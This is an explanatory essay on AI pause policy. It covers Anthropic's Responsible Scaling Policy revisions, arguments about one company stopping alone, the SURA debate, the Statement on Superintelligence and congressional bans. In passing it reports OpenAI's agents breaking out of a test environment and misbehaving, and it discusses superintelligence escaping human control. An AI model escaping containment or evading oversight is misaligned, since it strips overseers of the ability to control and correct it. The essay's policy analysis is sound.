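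Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite, defended it in a forum post under his own name. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. A good argument for this view is that if failing a test would stop the whole company, the staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model passed, or to define the required safeguards as ones already in place. A company with less at stake in the answer may describe its risks more honestly.

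Karnofsky expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments. He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers didn't.

This reply works for the versions from October 2024 onward, which had the clause about rivals. It is much weaker for the first version, which allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency and did not accept the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too. People who concluded in 2023 that Anthropic had promised to pause by itself had read the document correctly. GovAI also describes it as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate protections in time.

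Critics in 2023 predicted roughly what happened. They said competitive pressure would act on the rule as well as on the company, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing the rule. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly, before any model had forced it to decide whether to stop. That was better than keeping the old wording and quietly finding that every model passed. But its voluntary promise to stop lasted only until the company thought it might have to keep it, which is a reason to discount similar promises from any developer.

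### Later versions

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be the latest. For each version, the table lists the change that most affects when Anthropic would stop.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Anthropic must pause if safeguards for the next level aren't ready |
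| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Promises to delay in two situations replace the duty to pause |
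| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in other situations |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Anthropic narrows the threshold for automated AI research |

In version 3.1, Anthropic responded to readers by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the two promises don't apply. Anthropic says this changed nothing of substance, because it had always been free to pause. Any company is free to pause, so the addition is useful as a statement of attitude but gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

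The changes to the research threshold are more important, because both promises depend on it. The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If models normally improved by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would have to improve by the equivalent of about an 81-fold increase (9 times 9). Under version 3.4, AI tools that only keep progress from slowing do not meet the threshold, even if they make an enormous difference.

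By November, Anthropic had decided that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended securities filing dated November 10, but found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

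Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold earlier. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that the models had not crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement, so the rule leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever does the measuring.

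The two promises to delay could therefore apply now, depending on Anthropic's competitors. The company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications." It has since held back some models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but Amodei presented the company's recent measures as voluntary.

### One case under each rule

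Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. The safeguards the model needs are three months away, and a rival is one month behind.

Under the first version, Anthropic stops for three months. The rival passes it after one month and has a two-month lead by the time Anthropic resumes. That is a serious setback, and probably a larger one than it sounds if the rival's model is speeding up its research. Anthropic can't use the emergency clause unless the rival resembles a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, it can resume early only if its board changes the policy publicly, while everyone knows why.

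Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic first looks for temporary measures that give the same protection sooner, and has to stop if it finds none. But the rival is only a month from the same threshold, and if it has no equivalent safeguards and its model would seriously endanger the world, Anthropic may lower its own requirements and carry on, provided it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation. The pause could therefore last three months or end almost immediately.

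Under version 3.4, neither promise to delay applies to a model that could help people make a new biological weapon but couldn't greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic has said it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and extend them to more uses, but it doesn't have to wait for the stronger protections it recommends to the industry.

If the model has crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic can't be "in the lead" as the policy defines it, because a competitor will have a similar model in a month. If Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor can contain the risk, and no other developer is close, it must delay until its own protections are as good, which could take the full three months. Anthropic has no duty to delay if the competitor is careless or if Anthropic can't tell. It would still have to explain its decision in a Risk Report, possibly afterward, and its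 leaders would "strongly consider" pausing anyway.

The current rule is therefore strictest when other companies are careful. Anthropic would say this is intentional, since stopping achieves the most when others are also being careful, and a rival that proves its models are safe can now force Anthropic to match it. But the rule is most permissive when a rival is careless, which is the case that most worried the people who asked for a pause, because it then leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time.

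## The argument that one company stopping alone achieves little

A month before Anthropic dropped its unconditional duty to pause, its chief executive published the main argument against such a duty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He wrote that the basic recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will nearly as fast. He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce an agreement.

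Amodei and Anthropic have supplied the rest of the argument elsewhere. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Rivals are close behind. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.
2. The rivals would not stop. This is the claim in the January essay, about other companies and about authoritarian governments.
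3. A less careful developer would then lead. Anthropic gave this reason for its policy change in February, and in September Amodei wrote that not building AI could simply leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers."
4. The company that stopped would lose its influence. This follows from Amodei's "race to the top," which works best for a company in the lead.

If all four hold, a pause by one company delays dangerous AI only slightly and leaves worse actors in control of it. Anthropic said in June that a workable pause would have to include both American and Chinese companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

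The gap between developers is the only part of this argument that people can try to measure now. The claims about what rivals would do and how much influence Anthropic would lose are predictions. The claim about careless developers is partly a prediction and partly a judgment about who is careful.

### How much delay a lone pause buys

How much one company delays new capabilities by stopping alone depends partly on how far ahead it is. Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for T months. If all developers otherwise work at the same speed and nobody reacts to the pause, new capabilities arrive later by L or T months, whichever is smaller.

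If a company with a three-month lead stops for six months, its rival catches up after three months and then advances the frontier itself. The pause delays the frontier by only three months, and the company resumes work three months behind.

The table works through several cases. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Who stops | Lead | Length of pause | Delay to the frontier | Position on resuming |
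|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months behind |
| One company | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | Level |
| One company | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| Every US company | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Level with China |
| Every US company | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months ahead of China |
| Every US company | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months behind China |

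The American lead over China matters only if all the American companies stop. If Anthropic stops alone, another American company takes its place within a few months, long before a Chinese one could.

The argument is weaker against short pauses. If the leading company pauses for no longer than its lead, it delays the frontier by the full length of the pause and never falls behind. But Anthropic may have very little lead. CA23, a pseudonymous forum writer, expects it to end up with less than a month, according to the long critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026). In January, Amodei proposed lengthening the lead by having democracies deny autocracies the chips they need, then using the extra time to build AI more carefully.

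The true delay could be shorter than the formula gives if the company stops only its large training runs and continues its research, as Lifland's low estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests.

The delay could also be larger, because rivals learn from the leader. Suppose they work at half their normal speed when they have no new frontier model to learn from (the figure is invented). A rival three months behind would then need six months to catch up, so a six-month pause would delay the frontier by the full six months.

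*America First*, a newsletter essay, applies this idea to whole countries. American officials and companies often complain that Chinese developers distill American models, training their own models on the outputs. People also warn that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. *America First* points out that these two claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American models, Chinese developers may be able to keep up but not take the lead, and the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty.

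The author acknowledged that the evidence consisted mostly of "a few interesting tweets" and that the conclusion was speculation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was "definitely borrowing something" from American models, but Chinese laboratories had also invented techniques that American ones now use. The author wanted someone to measure how much of each foreign release came from the public capabilities of American models. This would help show how fast China could continue alone.

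The author also suggested that American companies could slow what they made public while continuing to improve their models internally. This might slow the Chinese companies and preserve the American lead, but it would do nothing about the dangers of models used only internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out of a test environment, not a public product.

The argument that a leader can slow its followers by stopping, because they depend on its work, is weaker for Anthropic alone. OpenAI and Google do their own frontier research, so they would probably slow down little if Claude stopped improving. The case for stopping alone is therefore stronger for the United States than for any one American company.

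### Whether anyone would follow

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to a pause. Supporters of stopping usually care more about the reaction than about the few months of delay.

OpenAI's halt after the July 2026 break-ins did not lead to a general stop. But OpenAI had stopped because its own agents had misbehaved, so its competitors could easily think the problem was OpenAI's. The response was much warmer in September, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the end of the same day. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

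That is evidence against the simplest form of the claim that rivals would never stop, but it isn't strong, because the executives were agreeing to slow down together, with governments making everyone comply. Executives give up nothing by agreeing to that until somebody slows down. None of this shows what would happen if a leading company stopped, explained its reasons and asked the others to join it.

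A short story posted on the forum LessWrong in the spring of 2026, written as a news report, imagined Anthropic pausing alone. In the story, Anthropic stops training new Claude models, with no date for resuming, but continues to sell its existing ones. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value within two days, and analysts put Anthropic's own loss at $150 billion to $250 billion. Five countries soon issue a joint statement. The author meant to challenge the assumption that a lone pause would have no effect, and argued that a company willing to lose so much money would be hard to dismiss as posturing.

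Several readers found the world's reaction implausible. In the story, Anthropic says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate" for its new models, and one reader objected that a company that valued compelling evidence would not stop without presenting some. Another thought that China's government mostly doesn't believe in the risk of extinction and mainly wants relief from American export controls. The same reader expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse because the company could no longer afford the computing power. The author accepted that governments would probably react more slowly, and put the chance of adequate legislation below 50% even if a serious global effort followed.

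One reader sketched a version they found more believable, in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its best model is dangerous. It spends weeks trying to fix the model and fails, then learns privately that other companies are seeing similar problems. Anthropic has outside evaluators check its evidence, presents the findings to its competitors and asks Congress to make every company stop. The pause is a small part of this plan, and most of the persuasion comes from the evidence.

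This fits what Amodei wrote in January. He saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but said it would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone then had. He also wanted the danger to be specific enough to write rules against. He was discussing government action, but rival companies would probably want the same things before giving up revenue.

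### Who would lead instead

Anthropic tends to assume that if it stopped, the least careful developer would take its place, which may not be true. OpenAI or Google would most likely lead instead. Both have safety teams, and the leaders of both have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. The harm from stopping depends on how much less safe the new leader would be, and Anthropic would have to show how large that difference is.

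Decker (2026) made a more indirect version of this argument in *Three Points on AI Safety*. He argued that careful companies need a lead, and some market power, to be able to do extra monitoring or delay releases, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. His post carried an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company, though he said his views were independent of his sponsor. His economic reasoning seems right, because a company with no lead can't delay a risky release without falling behind. A pause that uses up the lead today therefore makes later caution harder.

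CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but concedes that Anthropic's models are clearly better behaved than OpenAI's, that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. These points are probably not just company publicity, since such a severe critic accepts them.

To support his argument about China, Amodei has to show both that China would take the lead and that its lead would be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he found the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated." He asked how large the lead would be, in which abilities, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.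 If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, took the danger of losing ground more seriously. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. He thought a wiser civilization would probably be restraining AI development quite a lot, but listed unwise concessions to authoritarian regimes among the main ways that restraint could do net harm. He also worried about backlash, and about AI progress that accumulates during a halt reaching a society that hasn't adapted once the halt ends. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't establish that every pause would make things worse, and Carlsmith didn't claim that they do.

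Amodei himself says a company keeps some influence when it is behind. A pause might even increase Anthropic's influence for a while, because governments would want to know why it had stopped. Anthropic would lose influence later if customers and recruits left for companies with better models.

When Amodei announced the six-week postponement and the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a later issue of his newsletter. They had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before. The rise shows only that investors will tolerate a delay of a few weeks. A real pause without an end date might well wipe out much of the company's value, as the fictional one did.

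### The dispute over stopping anyway

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued about whether a careful company should stop even if nobody joined it. The blogger Scott Alexander started the exchange on October 31 with *Against SURA* (2026), which sorts strategies into two groups. One group, Plan A, is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which people could solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) or find ways to make the pause permanent.

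Plan C is for a world where Plan A fails. The companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead as they can. When they are close to superintelligence, they pause together to do alignment research, then release what they hope is a safe system just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander calls this "burning the lead."

Plan C makes the pause as long as the lead and starts it as late as possible. Alexander would wait because he thinks researchers learn most from models on the brink of superintelligence. He considers the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

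Alexander criticized a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." He said its supporters believe that a careful company must stop whether or not the race continues without it, and that its employees should quit, even those who work on alignment. They also believe that a careful country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race ahead. His main complaint was that SURA's supporters had no plan for what happens if the race goes on. He argued that they would ruin the chances of Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the odds of Plan A.

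Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that Plan A would probably fail and that the world needed a backup, which he called Alexander's strongest point. But he expected that reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out would, on balance, help both plans, although he wasn't certain. He also argued that the burden of proof is on the builders, who need "a damn good reason" to continue making something that might kill everyone.

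Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made the more practical reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (November 3, 2026). He accused Alexander of arguing against a weak version of the idea, and said Alexander admitted this deep in his own post. In Irving's version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and offers to adapt the definition as other companies and countries join. It moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

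Irving's pause answers Alexander's complaint about having no plan. It also limits the losses that Anthropic's argument predicts, because the company keeps selling its products and gets some safety research done during the pause. This isn't really SURA as Alexander defined it, which means much of the disagreement is about which proposal people are making.

Irving and Alexander also disagreed about whether a company would agree more easily to pause if the pause depended on others pausing too. Irving thought it might not, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. His own proposal has some of the same problem, because someone has to decide whether a competitor's vague promise or partial slowdown counts as following. A fixed date for resuming would make that decision easier, but rivals would then know how long they had to wait.

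People disagree about how reliably AI development could resume after a pause, which is important to the whole dispute. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, saw little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since people wouldn't forget something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thought a pause would probably bring a long slump, arguing that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. Both were considering a general halt. If one company stopped for a few months, investors could fund its competitors, so the field would keep its momentum and the company would bear the risk of not regaining its own.

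A second criticism was moral. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to reach powerful AI before the bad guys. He preferred Alexander's own older principle of acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

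That objection exposes a weakness in Anthropic's reasoning. Every developer can tell itself that its rivals are close, won't stop and are less careful. If they all believe this, they all continue, and each one's refusal to stop confirms the others' prediction. Anthropic may still be right that its rivals won't stop, but its own behavior is part of the reason.

Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the careful companies. He rejected surrendering alone once bargaining had failed, which he compared to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply at length and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a militia arms itself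 to do so before them, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that had defeated the cartels should then reward the militia.

The two sets of comparisons differ in where the danger comes from. Ukraine's soldiers protect their country and don't risk destroying it by serving. But if superintelligence might escape its makers' control, each developer that builds it adds to the danger, however good its intentions. The argument against stopping alone is therefore much more persuasive to someone who mainly fears that the wrong people will control AI than to someone who fears that humans will lose control of it.

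### Which lone pause the argument defeats

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), reported that Amodei has repeatedly estimated the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%. He supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% if another company gets there first. Under those assumptions, stopping alone is a bad bet.

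That follows if stopping never changes what anyone else does. Suppose instead that stopping might lead to a general slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, but that the chance would fall to 60% if Anthropic stopped for good and nobody followed. (Both figures are invented.) Stopping is then worthwhile only if the probability of a general slowdown is above 57%, which is high for one company's example to achieve.

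If Anthropic tries Irving's pause and nobody follows, it resumes from a slightly worse position. If the odds fall from 80% to 78%, for example, the pause would then be worthwhile if it had more than about a 12% chance of starting a general slowdown. A temporary pause would probably put less pressure on rivals than a permanent one, and so be less likely to start one. Still, reasonable people could put the chance at 12%, and evidence that alarmed other developers would raise it.

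Dearnaley also assumes that Anthropic will reach superintelligence first if it continues. With a lead of a month or less, that is far from certain. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and even a permanent stop is worthwhile if it has at least a 29% chance of starting a general slowdown.

The argument works against one kind of lone pause, in which a company with a small lead stops with no end date and without presenting persuasive evidence, hoping that the delay itself will make the world safer. The lead is too short for that, and the company would give up whatever good it could do by staying ahead. The argument is much weaker against a pause that lasts no longer than the lead, or one that ends on a set date if nobody else joins.

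The argument also fails for a company that no longer believes it can build AI safely. If Anthropic's own chance of success fell to the 60% that Dearnaley gave its rivals, it would gain nothing by building AI first, and even a small chance of persuading others to stop would favor stopping. Amodei accepts something close to this when he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Its rivals would still be just as close behind and just as likely to continue. Carlsmith noted that people who oppose restraint in every case must accept that "our plan is to die" in the scenarios where humanity needs restraint to survive.

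The argument also doesn't apply to a pause that rivals have agreed to keep, although people often use it that way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue Alexander wrote before the SURA dispute, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter is willing to discuss whether China would refuse, or agree and then cheat, but can't get the opponent to consider a pause that includes China.

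## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would bind every developer. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until building it has "strong public buy-in."

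The Future of Life Institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists an unusual mix of supporters. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to the Institute's newsletter. The Institute's list of open letters now shows 134,015 signatures for the call, over four times as many as the 2023 letter drew.

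The Institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, so the 64% is a better measure of support for a ban.

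### A ban defined by capability

The Statement's ban has no end date, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023. It wouldn't stop most current work because it covers only AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

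Mowshowitz, who had signed the Statement, gave a similar reading in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He pointed out that the Statement's loudest opponents didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

Anthropic's leaders expect faster progress, so the ban would matter more to them. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could be only one or two years away. He defined it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks more skillfully than the most capable humans, and can run as millions of copies. This is very close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence, so the signatories want to prohibit roughly what Anthropic is trying to build.

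A target defined by capability is also hard to enforce, because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Mowshowitz read the Statement as ruling out any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On that reading, someone would have to estimate that chance before each large training run, and the signatories didn't say who.

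Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. He also thought enforcing the ban would require a global authority with dangerous powers. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark's comparison is a good defense of signing a statement of principle, but it wouldn't help a company tell whether its next training run was legal.

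### What Anthropic said

Anthropic appears not to have responded publicly to the Statement. The Institute's announcement lists no signatories from the company, not even Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

On October 21, the day before the launch, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He was answering other critics and didn't mention superintelligence or a ban, though readers could easily mistake the statement for a reply to the call. He complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances" and defended the company's relations with the Trump administration, its support for a California safety law, its treatment of startups and the political neutrality of its models. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted America to secure its lead in AI, and that there were "risks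 we will not take, even if they would make money."

In the 2025 interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said he did not advocate stopping or pausing the technology, because doing so was "just not possible." He cited foreign adversaries and the "many trillions of dollars of capital" lined up against even mild restrictions. He preferred to look for safety measures that slowed AI only a little or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported that on another podcast that July, he said he got very angry when people called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down.

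### "Doomerism" and the burden of proof

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which he called stopping AI untenable, Amodei advised people to avoid "doomerism," meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI's risks. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. They used off-putting language and "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them." He thought this had made a backlash inevitable and polarized the issue of AI risk, so that by 2025 politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities.

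This passage is the closest Anthropic has come to a general answer to people who want a ban. But Amodei was describing an earlier period and didn't mention the Statement. He also wrote that many people had thought soberly about the risks for years.

Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, gives some support to the claim about a backlash. He declined to sign the 2023 letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. Still, he rejected the conclusion that worried people should keep quiet and ask only for small improvements. The Institute also seems to have learned from 2023, since a list that includes both Bannon and Rice is harder to dismiss as partisan.

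The signatories had already answered the complaint about evidence when the Statement came out. Russell said that, by developers' own account, their technology has "a significant chance to cause human extinction," and asked whether adequate safety measures were too much to require. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, objected to treating the debate as a fight between "doomers and optimists." He said nobody should release such a technology until its developers know it cannot escape human control.

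Amodei wanted strong evidence of danger before governments took drastic action, while the signatories want strong evidence of safety before anyone builds superintelligence. Amodei argued that regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right. If researchers studied a planned system and couldn't show that it was either safe or dangerous, development would continue under limited rules on Amodei's approach while they looked for more evidence, but would stop under the Statement.

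Amodei's approach makes sense for most technologies, because society can usually correct its mistakes. It is much riskier with superintelligence, because the decisive evidence of danger might be an irreversible disaster. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the signs of danger might be sudden and hard to spot. Russell's reply also has a weakness. A developer's estimate of the chance of extinction is a reason to worry, but a regulator can't use it to determine which systems are dangerous or what would make them safe.

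### How far Anthropic accepts the two conditions

Anthropic agrees with the signatories that developers should have to show their systems are safe. Its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends this to the whole industry, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to check. Neither side insists on certainty. Amodei wrote in November that developers can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but can make them "very small." Mowshowitz likewise doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for an acceptable level of risk.

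The Statement and Anthropic differ over whose judgment is enough to proceed. The Statement requires broad agreement among scientists, which does not exist. Lifland wrote in December that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, though Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Under the Statement, such a dispute among experts would keep the ban in place. Anthropic, by contrast, continues developing AI as long as its own leaders are confident, and has said it would stop if they lost that confidence.

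Anthropic's leaders often sound like the signatories when they discuss public consent. A few weeks after the launch, Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a "wider deliberative process" was "currently missing" (News Times, 2026). Co-founder Olah, in remarks about an encyclical by Pope Leo, asked for more participation from religious communities, governments "and indeed all people."

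None of them offered the public a veto. In September, Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used," a weaker demand than a say in whether companies build it. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, had complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Anthropic agrees that a few companies shouldn't make these decisions alone, but it keeps building while the process it wants doesn't exist, which leaves the decisions with those companies for now.

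The signatories didn't say how to measure "strong public buy-in" or whether it means the public of one country or of the whole world. Companies might also try to win that support with advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembered people there saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or the public wouldn't let them build it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few have, but the inventors of the cellphone didn't warn that their technology might kill everyone, as some AI developers have.

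Amodei came closest to the Statement's position when he discussed recursive self-improvement, which many people consider the most likely route to superintelligence. He wrote in September that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all," leaving open the possibility that nobody should.

### Bills in Congress

Some lawmakers have since tried to turn demands like these into law. Anthropic does not appear to have taken a public position on any of their bills.

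In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), which quotes the Statement in its findings. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from losing their jobs to AI, and kept data centers from raising electricity bills. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws.

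Sanders listed Amodei among the industry leaders who had called for "reasonable pauses," because he had said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. But the American moratorium would start whether or not other countries slowed down. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei had supported expanding America's energy supply to win the AI race, which is hard to reconcile with a halt to data centers. But he had also wanted to keep American chips out of Chinese data centers, which the bill would probably do, though its export ban could also cover American allies.

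In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Much of the public opposition to data centers is about energy costs and the environment, so people who support a moratorium don't necessarily support prohibiting superintelligence.

In August, Sanders also wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). Amodei does not appear to have answered. Five days after the letter, he wrote on X that Anthropic had favored policies that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026).

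In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office reminded Anthropic of its 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic had already replaced that promise in February, so Sanders couldn't hold the company to it, though he could have criticized the company for dropping it.

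The bill goes much further than the Statement. Its ban would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. It would also halt development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency sets safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." Some models already on sale might meet that definition, whereas the Statement concerns only AI that outperforms every human at nearly everything. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This provision might already cover some of Anthropic's models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

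A person could therefore sign the Statement and still oppose this bill. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call, which reported his remarks, did not specify whether Anthropic was among these opponents.

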